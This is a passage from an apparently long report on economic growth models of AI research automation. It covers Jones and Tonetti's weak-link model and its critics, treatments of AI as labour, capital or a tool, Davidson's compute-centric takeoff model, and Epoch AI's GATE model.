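With Φ at 0.95 and population growth of 1 per cent a year, long-run growth is 19 per cent a year. The speed-up is slow only in the sense that the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. A Φ of 0.95 is also close to 1, above which growth eventually explodes. In Jones and Tonetti's rough formula tying Φ to the data, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 while keeping θ at 1.7 per cent moves Φ from about 1 to 1.3. In the January draft, the calibrated model already had Φ above 1.

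### The slow path and the fast path

The simulations start in 2020. In the March version of the private-business case, growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the computer case, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks.

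The table compares the drafts. The January column includes a figure for 2080 from Charles Jones's February slides, and the May column comes from his talk. Income is shown as a multiple of what it would be if growth had stayed at its initial trend.

| Simulation | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business: income in 2060 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| Private business: income in 2080 | 1.55 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
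| Computers: growth in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Computers: income in 2040 | – | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The slow path has hardly changed between drafts, even though the model went from explosive to non-explosive. The fast path is much more sensitive to such changes. Its calendar dates are also already wrong, because the US economy did not start growing at more than 4 per cent in 2020. They make more sense as years since machines in general began to improve like computers.

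Jones and Tonetti run each case with three assumptions about the hardest tasks. With full automation, machines take over every task by some finite date. With incomplete automation, people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include caring for a confused dementia patient at night and rewiring a renovated building. In the baseline, which lies between these two, the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and s stays roughly constant. The growth figures above are for the baseline.

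In the private-business case, all three paths look the same for about 75 years. As in the earlier models, whether α can reach 1 determines whether income becomes infinite or nearly stagnates, but in 2050 nobody could tell from GDP which path the economy was on. A forecaster who believes this slow calibration can ignore the question for most purposes. In the computer case, the answer matters within a few decades.

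Even there, weak links slow the acceleration. A one-equation version of the loop with Φ = 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2 per cent reaches infinity after 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 years because people still do some of the essential tasks for much of that time.

Readers have tended to take Charles Jones's essay as predicting the slow path. Conversable Economist concludes from it that AI's effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two. Jones is less definite, considering it distinctly possible that growth accelerates, though he expects weak links to delay the gains. He also points out that weak links may make the harms arrive sooner, because damage to one essential link can be very costly. Someone who misuses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering could do great harm, for example by hacking the financial system, long before AI has automated enough tasks to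 make everyone rich.

### What the critics dispute

Jones and Tonetti's case for a low σ rests mainly on estimates of how easily machinery replaces labour. A survey of such studies finds an average elasticity of 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Since companies in those studies could also move tasks from people to machines, the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. Jones and Tonetti add that computers' share of income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent even though computing power grew enormously, as expected if σ is below 1. But both arguments concern the whole economy, and neither is direct evidence about research, where the model uses the same σ.

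The two critics who have examined the model most closely do not dispute its value of σ. In July 2026 the blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who gives the model's σ as 0.2, argued that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That is correct in this model, because better ideas raise machines' productivity by the same percentage at every task. In reality some machine tasks improve slowly too, and the blogger expects energy to be among the limits after 2030. In that case, σ would matter as much in an economy limited by energy as in one limited by human labour.

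Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions the structure around σ. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, so a better machine doesn't help a person do a bottleneck task. But people often work with AI, and if that makes them faster at the bottlenecks, growth is less constrained than the model implies. Jones and Tonetti could answer that such a task is really several smaller ones, some of which AI has automated. That answer works only if the parts can be separated, and they often can't be in judgement calls, where people spend much of their time going back and forth with the tool.

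The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in the faster simulation. The difference comes almost entirely from robots, which the blogger expects to match a typical worker at general labour around the end of this decade, so that by about 2030 AI would outdo people at whichever of the "human" tasks growth needs. The evidence is mostly about cognitive work, particularly the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. The claim that this progress carries over to physical work needs the most support, but the only support offered is some recent demonstrations of robot dexterity. Charles Jones's example of self-driving cars suggests slower progress, since they are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 race held by the US defence research agency DARPA.

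Coey gives a different reason to expect faster automation. The model assumes that ideas improve machines equally at all tasks, but companies have a strong incentive to aim research at the bottlenecks. They had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, though, and the estimated θ already includes the effect of any such targeting. The objection holds only if AI makes it easier to aim research at bottlenecks than it was in that period.

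Coey argues that AI may help scientists to find and combine earlier work, which would lower β, and to avoid dead ends, which would raise λ. Jones and Tonetti hold both fixed at values from past research. Coey also notes that their model has a single stock of ideas, so an AI that improves AI cannot advance faster than the rest of the economy. This seems the most serious objection for anyone interested in research itself. If research uses the same mix of tasks as the whole economy, AI research can't be automated before nursing or construction is, yet software research needs few of the tasks in those jobs. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

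Both critics doubt that history is a guide. Bayesian Investor points out that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that learn general skills. Even the "break with the past" calibration extends the computer industry's record from 1987 to 2017. Charles Jones said in an interview with Stanford GSB (2026) that he goes back and forth on how different AI is from earlier automation. Kling (2026), in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, quotes the published essay's warning that its perspective "will likely prove to be incorrect on many dimensions".

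Better AI benchmarks would probably not end the argument. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of forecasts, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

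## Does it matter whether AI is counted as labour, capital or a tool?

Jones and Tonetti treat AI as capital, one more machine that companies buy. Other economists add AI systems to the workforce, or treat AI as a tool that makes each researcher more productive. These treatments put AI into research effort, R, in different ways:

| Role of AI | Research effort | Research effort without people |
|---|---|---|
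| Labour | R = L + X | X |
| Capital | R = K^α L^(1−α) | 0 |
| Tool | R = M L | 0 |

L is human researchers and X is AI research input, as in the earlier sections. K is the stock of research machines, including the computers that run AI, and M is the factor by which AI multiplies each person's output. R then enters the idea production function as before. The labour equation usually leads to the most dramatic forecasts, but calling AI "labour" explains only a small part of this.

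### AI as labour

A richer economy can build more machines but not more people. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews what happens if AI removes that limit.

They write output as Y = A K^d, where K is everything the economy can build from its own output and d is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1 per cent. The economy also spends part of its output on research, and 1 per cent more research effort eventually raises technology, A, by λ/β per cent. Raising both K and research effort by 1 per cent therefore eventually raises output by d + λ/β per cent. When that sum is above 1, growth speeds up through the same loop as in the singularity condition of Aghion and colleagues.

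Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/β = 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' work on the US economy, so growth accelerates if d is above 0.68. At present d is only roughly 0.3, the contribution of machines, because people do the rest of the work. If AI can do people's jobs, the economy can build workers as well as machines, and d rises to about 1, which is above the threshold.

Land and energy would bring d back down, since the supply of land is fixed and energy supplies may grow slowly. By this formula, such inputs would have to account for almost a third of output to stop the acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu think this unlikely, though they concede that growth might stop accelerating before it reaches 30 per cent a year, their threshold for explosive growth.

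In another calculation they leave out technological progress and let the economy simply buy AI workers:

(rate of change of X) = f s Y / c − w X

The economy invests a share s of its output and spends part of that investment on AI workers, which cost c dollars each and wear out over time. If labour's share of output is 0.7, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year when c is below 150,000 × s^(10/7) dollars. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c from the computing power of the human brain. At 10^15 operations per second and 2023 hardware prices, an AI worker costs about $15,000, and the economy needs to invest about 20 per cent of its output to reach that growth rate. At 10^16 operations per second, a higher estimate for the brain, the worker costs $150,000 and the economy would need to invest all of its output.

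So whether the model gives explosive growth at those prices depends on a tenfold uncertainty about the brain. The price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which strengthens the case for explosive growth if capable AI takes a decade or two to arrive. But the estimate leaves out the cost of robots and any rise in computing prices as demand grows. Erdil and Besiroglu do not strongly endorse the result.

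MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply the same idea to research in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI's contribution is comparable to the human contribution, total research effort would grow at roughly AI's rate, and they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

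Suppose human cognitive labour grows 4 per cent a year and AI labour grows 500 times as fast, which multiplies it by 21 every year. If AI starts with a hundredth of the research labour that people supply, it will supply about a fifth as much as they do after one year, 4.4 times as much after two, and 93 times as much after three. Total research effort rises by only about a fifth in the first year but is 94 times the human level by the end of the third.

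Fitting a century of progress into a decade takes far more than ten times today's research effort, because ideas get harder to find. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, which fits the ratio of 0.32, research effort must grow 3.7 per cent a year to keep technology growing at its historical 1.2 per cent. Over a century, that adds up to about 1,100 years of research at today's level, so doing it in ten years takes an average of 110 times today's effort. AI labour that grew 21-fold a year would pass that level within two years of matching human research effort. On the labour equation, then, a century of progress in a decade remains possible even if ideas get much harder to find.

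The claim that AI could deliver a century of progress in a decade is harder to sustain if people keep some of the research work. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, unlimited AI that can do 90 per cent of research tasks raises research effort at most a hundredfold, just short of what the claim requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse do make their claim conditional on AI that can "meaningfully substitute for human research labour", and they expect smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

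Their count of AI labour also mixes quantity with quality. The computing power used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms reduce the computing power needed by roughly another factor of three a year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements after training add a further factor of three. Much of this makes each system more capable, and there is no obvious way to convert capability into a number of researchers.

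### AI as capital

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, start from the observation that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, needs a great deal of computing power. A field that adopts it should therefore rely more on machines. Their idea production function is

(rate of change of A) = δ K^κ L^γ A^(1−β)

where κ and γ are the percentages by which progress speeds up when a lab has 1 per cent more machines or 1 per cent more researchers. This is the task model with σ = 1. The exponent κ equals λα and γ equals λ(1−α), so the automated share is also the share of its budget that an efficient lab would spend on machines.

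In the long run machines grow as fast as the whole economy, at the growth rate of technology plus that of the population, n. Substituting this into the equation gives

g_A = (κ + γ) n / (β − κ)

The exponent on machines is subtracted from β because better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy gives its researchers more machines. A single permanent rise in κ therefore raises growth for good, provided γ doesn't fall by more than κ rises. This result depends on σ being 1. With σ below 1, a single increase in automation raises growth only temporarily, as in the earlier example of AI that takes over 90 per cent of research tasks and no more.

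To measure the exponents, Besiroglu and colleagues collected 151 computer-vision models, published between 2012 and 2021, that classified photographs or located objects in them. For each model, they recorded the computing power it used and its improvement over the earlier models that researchers used as baselines. They measured the quality of each team with a neural network trained on about 49,000 machine learning papers to predict citations and journal rank from the authors' records.

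With both tasks combined, 1 per cent more computing was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress, and 1 per cent more human skill with 0.28 to 0.30 per cent faster progress. These results suggest an efficient lab would spend about a third of its budget on computing, with a range of 29 to 44 per cent across all the estimates. US university science and engineering departments spend between 3 and 20 per cent on equipment. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that if all research became as dependent on machines as computer vision, US productivity growth would rise to between 2.1 and 2.4 per cent a year, from an average of 1.2 per cent since 1948.

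The growth estimate is less robust than the measurements. The published figures match the formula if the population grows 1 per cent a year, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.4. Besiroglu and colleagues took those values of β and γ from earlier studies and used their own data only for the share of spending on machines, but those data give a γ of about 0.3. With both measured exponents in the formula, growth is 1.2 or 1.5 per cent a year. That is a third to two-thirds higher than the 0.9 per cent the formula gives for research that spends 5 per cent of its budget on machines. With a β of 2.5, as in one of Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the US economy, the gain shrinks to between 6 and 20 per cent.

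Besiroglu and colleagues also tested their assumption that σ is 1, and their estimates cluster tightly around 1. The test uses an approximation that is accurate only when σ is close to 1, so it is better at confirming the assumption than at detecting a very different value. The data also cover only the computing power that researchers used to train vision models. Those models didn't design experiments, so the data can't show how well AI would replace the people who did.

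### AI as a tool

In the equation R = M L, AI produces no research without researchers, but that doesn't limit how much it can speed up growth. If the multiplier M grows at a steady rate g_M, technology's long-run growth rate is λ(g_L + g_M)/β. With λ = 1, β = 2.5 and the number of researchers growing 1 per cent a year, technology grows 0.4 per cent a year without AI. A tool that doubles each researcher's output every ten years raises that to 3.2 per cent.

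Better tools can even make growth explode. If each 1 per cent improvement in technology makes researchers m per cent more productive, this lowers β by λm. If λm is larger than β, a constant number of people produce ever faster growth. For the US economy, m would have to be above 2.5, which is very high, but for a field like chipmaking, where β is 0.2, m would only have to be above 0.2.

AI may also help researchers to choose what to work on. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl built a model of this, which Trammell and Korinek summarise. New ideas come from combining old ones, and a researcher knows only some of the ideas that exist. The number she knows is A^k, with k between 0 and 1. With 10 ideas there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations, with 20 ideas about a million. If C is the number of combinations, each researcher's discoveries are

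δ (C^e − 1)/e

The parameter e measures how well a researcher finds the useful combinations as their number grows. As e approaches 0, the formula becomes δ ln C, so discoveries rise only in proportion to the number of ideas she knows. This is the ordinary idea production function, with 1 − β = k.

If e is even slightly above zero, the number of combinations rises faster than any power of A as technology improves, so output becomes infinite in finite time. At e = 0.1, a researcher who knows 100 ideas makes about a thousand times as many discoveries as one who knows 10, compared with ten times as many at e = 0. AI that permanently raised researchers' e would cause a singularity even if it did no research itself. Trammell and Korinek conclude that e is presumably zero today, since nothing like this has happened.

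AI could also let researchers know more of the existing ideas, as search engines perhaps already have. That raises k, which lowers β and speeds up long-run growth without an explosion.

The singularity in this model requires k above zero, which means β below 1. Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β for the whole economy are far above 1. With β that high, researchers would have to know fewer ideas as technology advanced, and better search would not produce an explosion. The model is more plausible for a field with a low β, though it still assumes that useful combinations never become too rare for better search to keep helping.

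Companies may not want to use AI to search more widely, either. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models a company that chooses how different the ideas it combines should be. Very different ideas fit together less often but lead to bigger innovations. AI makes such ideas relatively easier to combine, but it also helps rivals, and a company profits from an innovation only until the next one replaces it. A big innovation also creates more opportunities for the rivals who will replace it.

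In Bazzichi and colleagues' baseline simulation, companies combine increasingly distant ideas as AI does more research tasks, until it does about 80 per cent of them. After that companies become more cautious, but growth keeps rising because innovations come more often. With other settings, companies become more cautious once AI does 25 per cent of tasks, and growth peaks at about 70 per cent. The settings are illustrative, so the percentages aren't forecasts. If big innovations gave rivals no extra opportunities, more AI would always lead companies to combine more distant ideas.

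They cite mixed evidence on how AI affects the breadth of research. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but that the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5 per cent. Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, increased basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures.

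### The same equations under different names

The capital equation can be rewritten as R = L × (K/L)^α, which describes a tool with a multiplier, M = (K/L)^α, that depends on how many machines each researcher has. With α = 0.5 and a thousand units of machinery per researcher, M is about 32 whether AI is called capital or a tool. Labour and capital are also hard to tell apart, since Erdil and Besiroglu's AI workers are produced through investment and wear out, just as machines do.

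Calling AI labour, capital or a tool suggests different reasons for growth in the input. The human workforce grows with the population, capital grows with output, and the simple tool equation takes its multiplier from outside the model. The difference matters because the acceleration Erdil and Besiroglu describe depends on a workforce that grows as the economy gets richer. But capital also grows this way, so the acceleration still occurs if AI is counted as capital, as long as AI can do the same work.

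Trammell and Korinek show what does change the outcome. In their version of the research model, people make all the goods, the economy invests a constant share of its output in machines, and the number of researchers is fixed. Whether growth explodes then depends on σ between machines and researchers:

| σ | Output becomes infinite in finite time if | Can research go on without people? |
|---|---|---|
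| Below 1 | β < 0 | No |
| 1 | β < λα | No |
| Above 1 | β < λ | Yes |

With λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, growth explodes in the second and third rows but not in the first. The automated share appears in the condition only when σ = 1. When σ is below 1, the automated share affects long-run growth only if it keeps rising.

The comparison also shows that, in these models, AI that assists research can have larger effects than AI that automates it. Machines that take over nine-tenths of research tasks at σ = 0.5 produce a one-off gain, while Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's search tool, which takes over none, can lead to a singularity. Anyone forecasting modest effects from assisting AI therefore has to explain why the assistance would stop improving or improve slowly, and can't rely only on the fact that people are still necessary.

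### Does calling AI "labour" assume autonomy?

The equation R = L + X adds AI (X) to human labour (L), so research continues even when L is zero. Using it for any amount of AI assumes that AI can do the whole job, and explosive growth follows easily from that assumption. On this reading, calling AI "labour" already assumes that it can replace human researchers.

The task model also gives the labour equation, R = L + X, as long as α is at least X/(L + X). The equation therefore requires very little AI autonomy while AI is scarce, and more as AI becomes plentiful.

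In the illustration of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, AI labour was about a fifth of human research labour after one year. The equation then holds if AI can do 17 per cent of research tasks, but the requirement rises to 82 per cent after two years and 99 per cent after three. Most of the acceleration comes in the third year, when AI would need to be able to do almost all research tasks alone. Evidence that AI labour grows 21-fold a year would therefore not be enough. The range of research tasks that AI can do alone would also have to widen fast enough to keep pace, and growth in computing power and algorithms doesn't measure that.

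Erdil and Besiroglu avoid the problem by stating openly that their results concern AI that can flexibly substitute for people. They treat doubts about this assumption as objections to the scenario, one of which is that people may not trust AI systems enough to let them make important decisions. They point out that keeping people in those roles has the same effect as AI being unable to do the work, because some tasks stay human either way. If a quarter of tasks stayed human and σ were about 1/3, they think explosive growth could well fail to happen. Under the formula for the ceiling, output could then rise at most eightfold, however many AI workers the economy built.

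The name can also make AI sound less autonomous than it is in the model. Bazzichi and colleagues call AI a research assistant, but in their equations it performs a share α of research tasks with no person involved, and companies use it for those tasks because it costs less than a researcher. The task model defines this as automation. If α is above 0.17, their "assistant" is more autonomous than the "labour" of the previous example was in its first year, when AI needed to do only 17 per cent of the tasks.

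## How do compute-centric takeoff models represent the automation of research?

The labour equation holds only while the range of research tasks that AI can do alone keeps pace with the number of AI workers. Compute-centric models are meant to predict that range. They assume that AI can do a task once developers have trained a system with enough computing power, so the automated share of tasks, α, rises as training runs grow.

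Tom Davidson built an influential compute-centric model at the foundation Open Philanthropy and described it in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He set out to estimate the length of what forecasters call "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from doing a modest part of human work to doing all of it. He applied the task model of Aghion, Jones and Jones to the production of goods and to two kinds of research, on chips and on AI algorithms. The research institute Epoch AI programmed the model and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduced a website where anyone can change the model's settings.

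### How much computing power a task needs

Davidson measures a training run in effective compute, the number of calculations that would have given the same result with the algorithms of 2020:

effective compute = dollars spent × calculations per dollar × software efficiency

Better chips raise the second term, and better algorithms raise the third. If a new method halves the number of calculations needed to train an AI, software efficiency doubles. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the three terms' growth rates, so rates of 30, 40 and 40 per cent a year give 110 per cent. Davidson's rates compound continuously, so at that rate effective compute triples each year.

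Davidson then estimates the effective compute needed to train an AI that could do virtually every cognitive task, including the thinking in manual jobs, such as a plumber's decision about which pipe to replace. He starts from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who compared AI systems with the brain and extrapolated trends in machine learning. Her median estimate for AI that would transform the economy was about 10^35 calculations. Davidson multiplies this by ten, to 10^36, because an AI that does everything is harder to build. The largest training run in 2022 used about 3 × 10^24.

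Tom Davidson defines takeoff as beginning when AI can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, so automating 20 per cent would be worth about $10 trillion a year. A task counts only if companies would find it profitable to automate and could reorganise the work within a year.

The effective compute gap is the factor by which effective training compute has to grow between that point and full automation. Nobody has observed it, so *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of Davidson's work, uses indirect evidence. For example, studies of humans suggest that a 10 per cent larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. If AI models followed the same pattern, making a model ten times larger would add about 110 points, enough to raise its IQ from 45 to 155. Training compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so the gap would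 be a factor of about 100.

AI's uneven abilities suggest a wider gap. In a colleague's extrapolation of the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a set of language tests, the models mastered the easiest test with 10,000 to 100,000 times less training compute than the hardest, and real jobs vary more than language tests do. But companies may find it hard to automate only parts of a job. Many jobs might then become automatable at about the same time, once AI had learned nearly all the parts, which would narrow the gap.

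Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, though a factor as low as 10 or as high as 100 million would not surprise him. The comparison with IQ is especially weak, because AI does not acquire skills in the order people do. Davidson notes that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head.

Crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes 11 to 15 years at the growth rates in Cotra's projections. The rest of Davidson's model is about why it might take much less time.

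### Research in Davidson's equations

In Davidson's model, AI takes over a task once developers have completed a large enough training run and there is enough computing power to run AIs in place of all the people who do the task. For the second condition, Davidson assumes that the hardest tasks take 10^17 calculations a second and the easiest fifth take 10^15. He also assumes that an AI researcher does as much as 60 people, a figure he gets by multiplying 10 for faster thinking, 3 for working without sleep or leisure and 2 for better motivation. In his simulations the training run is nearly always the binding condition, so the model represents autonomy as a threshold of training compute for each task.

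In the simplest version, where σ is 1, the three equations are:

Software research: R = L^(1−α) X^α

Chip research: R = K^0.3 [L^(1−α) X^α]^0.7

Goods and services: Y = K^0.5 [L^(1−α) X^α]^0.5

L stands for the people in each activity, X for the AI and K for the equipment. Disembodied AI can replace people but not equipment, which accounts for 30 per cent of the inputs to chip research and half of the inputs to goods production.

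*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the full version, which replaces these formulas with three nested CES functions. In each, the inner function combines all the cognitive tasks, some done by people and some by AI. The outer function combines the result with equipment or, for software research, with computing power for experiments. The inner elasticity of substitution (σ), between cognitive tasks, stops mattering once AI can do all of them. The outer σ, between cognitive work and equipment or computing power, still matters after that, since even an unlimited number of AI researchers would need laboratories and chips.

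For goods, Davidson reports that unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP only about fourfold if equipment and technology stayed the same. If equipment accounts for half of production, that implies an outer σ of two-thirds. He chose values closer to 1 for research because of a thought experiment about billions of copies of the smartest people, running at a hundred times normal speed. It seemed to him that they could speed up research a great deal, but could not raise the supply of goods and services by nearly as much with existing technology.

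The table gives the most that unlimited cognitive work can multiply output by while equipment stays fixed, calculated with Davidson's shares.

| σ between equipment and cognitive work | Goods | Chip research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 123 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 51,000 |

It is hard to tell a σ of 0.67 from one of 0.8 by thought experiment, but in chip research the ceiling is 11 times as high at 0.8. Higher values of σ make takeoff faster. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have since estimated σ between computing power and researchers at AI companies, and their estimates are above or below 1 depending on how they measure computing power.

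### How spending and automation speed each other up

Davidson assumes that companies and governments at some point "wake up" to the value of AI and invest much faster. Spending on the largest training run then grows at about 97 per cent a year, mostly because that run uses a rising share of the world's AI chips. Once that share stops rising, growth falls to about 22 per cent, the rate at which he expects chip production to expand. Funding for software research grows at 25 per cent a year and for chip research at 17 per cent.

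These investments alone would shorten takeoff considerably. Growth of 97 per cent a year in spending, about 23 per cent in chips and 31 per cent in software adds up to roughly 150 per cent a year, which closes a 10,000-fold gap in about six years. Over those six years, the largest run's share of the world's AI chips would have to rise almost a hundredfold, so takeoff would take longer if that share reached its limit first.

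AI's own work adds to this. Better software lets developers train AI that does more tasks and run more copies of AI on the tasks it already does. Both effects raise research effort, which improves the software further. Better chips have the same two effects, but only after factories have made them. Automating the wider economy makes it richer, so it spends more on chips. In all three cases, a larger X and a larger α reinforce each other.

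Davidson calculates when AI starts to matter more than extra hiring. If effective compute grows at 100 per cent a year and σ is 1, AI adds α times 100 percentage points to the annual growth of software research effort. That exceeds the 25 points from extra funding once α passes 0.25. The threshold is also about 0.25 for chip research, and 0.45 for spending on chips.

With σ below 1 the thresholds are higher. Davidson guesses about 35 per cent for software research, but they could be much higher. If σ is two-thirds and each automated task gets a hundred times as much AI work as each remaining task gets human work, AI has to do 77 per cent of the tasks before growth in the number of AIs adds as much as the extra funding does. These calculations hold α fixed, so they leave out the gain from automating further tasks. As in the model of Aghion and colleagues, that gain keeps research speeding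 up when tasks are complements. It depends on how quickly training runs pass the thresholds, so the size of the gap affects takeoff more than the level of α at any one time.

Open Philanthropy's summary of the simulations gives a median of three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do them all. Closing a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute in that time requires more than twentyfold growth a year. Investment alone would close it in roughly six years, so AI's contribution to research and production cuts takeoff by about half. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Davidson forecasts significantly superhuman AI within a year of AI that can do all cognitive tasks.

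An example in Davidson's report shows why he expects research to go so fast once it is fully automated. He supposes that 20,000 people work on AI software today and double its efficiency every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time of full automation, ideas are harder to find, so the next doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. If developers trained the AI with 10^32 calculations over four months, a tenth of those computers could run about 100 million AI researchers. They would finish this doubling in about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month.

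The example sets the duplication parameter λ to 1, although Davidson's best guess is about two-thirds. If research effort has grown a hundredfold by the time AI takes over, 2 million people are doing the research. Replacing them with 100 million AIs speeds up progress 50-fold at λ = 1 but only about 14-fold at λ = 2/3, where the doubling takes nearly two months. Waiting for experiments would slow progress further. Even so, full automation speeds up software research greatly in this example.

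In one variant of Davidson's model, running more copies of a weaker AI can make up for a training run that is too small. AI companies have a great deal of computing power to run AI on, so software research becomes fully automated much sooner, and the speed-up comes earlier. The main version has no such trade-off, so a million copies of an AI just below the threshold for automating a task add nothing to that task.

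### What the 2023 model leaves out

The model automates chip and software research but no other research, so better medicines or materials do not add to its GDP. Davidson argues that automating other research would have a smaller effect at first than automating production, because doubling the inputs to production doubles output at once, whereas doubling research effort only doubles the rate of progress. His three-year figure is therefore an estimate of how fast AI itself improves, and we can learn little from it about the speed of science in general.

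In a later discussion, Davidson named two other omissions. The model assumes that people who lose a task to AI move to another one immediately, so nobody is unemployed until AI can do everything. He thinks this distorts the results little for AI research, where he doesn't expect AI to take over one whole job while the others remain untouched. The model also leaves out companies' profit incentives, which he considers a significant weakness.

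Davidson's model also leaves out the time people spend checking AI's work. He divides work into its smallest units and gives each one either to people or to AI. Checking could be one of these tasks, and he allows for new human work by letting the tasks that AI can't do grow in importance. But once AI can do every task, human checking no longer limits research in the model. If a researcher still had to spend an hour checking every 50 hours' worth of AI work, research effort could never rise more than about 50-fold per person, however many AIs the lab ran.

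Several of the settings are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson expected software efficiency to grow at about 31 per cent a year. He calculated a faster rate from image recognition, then halved the effect of research on software efficiency because researchers get quicker feedback on an established test than on something nobody has built before. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold over 2019–2026, which works out at efficiency growth of about 94 per cent a year. That is three times Davidson's rate, but GPT-2 is also a fixed and by now easy target, so his reason for caution applies here as well.

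In this report's notation with λ = 1, his settings imply a β of 0.8 for software and 0.19 for chips. The value for chips is very close to the estimate for chip density from Bloom and colleagues' figures. His simulations used values of β for software from 0.2 to 1.25, which include cases where software research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips and cases where it could not. He also let β rise as chips and algorithms approached their physical limits.

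Newer models separate kinds of computing power that Davidson largely combined. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish computing power for training AI, for running it and for experiments, and treat data as another input. Any of these, or human labour, can become a bottleneck. They measure AI's abilities with an index of benchmark results, so they don't need to guess the training requirement for automating each share of tasks. This avoids the least certain part of Davidson's model, but the index doesn't show which research tasks AI can do without a person. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a case where AI becomes very good at optimising algorithms without improving much at other work, whereas in Davidson's model both abilities come from the same training run.

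### GATE: choosing how much to invest

Davidson's model takes the growth of AI spending as given. *GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, addresses this gap by calculating how much an economy should invest in AI. Each year, a planner chooses how much output to spend on chips, research and other equipment, aiming to maximize people's consumption over time, with future consumption discounted. If AI becomes more valuable, the planner invests more in it, which makes AI more capable and the economy richer.

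GATE links computing power to automation much as Davidson's model does. AI can do a task once the computing power used for training passes that task's threshold, and the computing power used for running AI determines how many "digital workers" each automated task gets. The planner has to divide its chips between training a larger system, which widens the range of automated tasks, and running more copies of the current one, which gets more work done in the existing range.

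Users of Epoch's model can choose whether people whose tasks AI takes over all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce for good. The earlier ceiling formulas correspond to these two cases. At σ = 0.5, with 90 per cent of tasks automated, the ceiling is 100 if people move and 10 if they leave. Epoch left out partial movement to keep the model manageable.

In GATE's research module, the economy spends money on chip and software research, which makes computing power cheaper and algorithms more efficient, with ideas getting harder to find as in the idea production function. The module has no researchers who compete with AI for tasks, so AI speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer, much as in Jones and Tonetti's model, where labs receive a share of GDP. If AI systems replace researchers within AI companies long before they transform the rest of the economy,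 GATE will underestimate how fast AI improves. GATE also has no setting for testing what happens when people keep a tenth of AI research tasks.

In the simulations, automation raises output, higher output funds more chips and research, and these allow more automation. How strongly growth accelerates depends on the user's settings, including the cost of expanding production quickly, limits on energy and heat, and σ. Users can also include a fixed input such as land, which restricts output even when AI does all the work.

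The planner in the basic version foresees the future perfectly, which tends to exaggerate investment. In one optional module, the planner is unsure how much computing power full automation takes and learns from what happens. Epoch expects this uncertainty to moderate investment and automation. In another, the planner ignores part of research's benefit to society, as a company does when competitors copy its discoveries, and invests too little in research. Both versions seem closer to how companies behave than the basic one.

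Epoch acknowledges several limits of GATE. The model includes no productivity growth from anything other than AI, so it can't capture the effects of AI speeding up medicine or materials science. It leaves out the quantity and quality of data and reduces all algorithmic progress to a single number. Its list of tasks is fixed, although new tasks might appear as AI takes over old ones, and it doesn't distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones. It also doesn't separately model the cost of checking AI's work.

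In its documentation, Epoch AI recommends GATE for general patterns and calls its quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". The program may also fail to find the planner's best choice for some settings. Epoch advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result persists. A precise growth rate from GATE therefore deserves little weight unless many nearby settings give similar rates.

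### Coding and judgement in the AI Futures model

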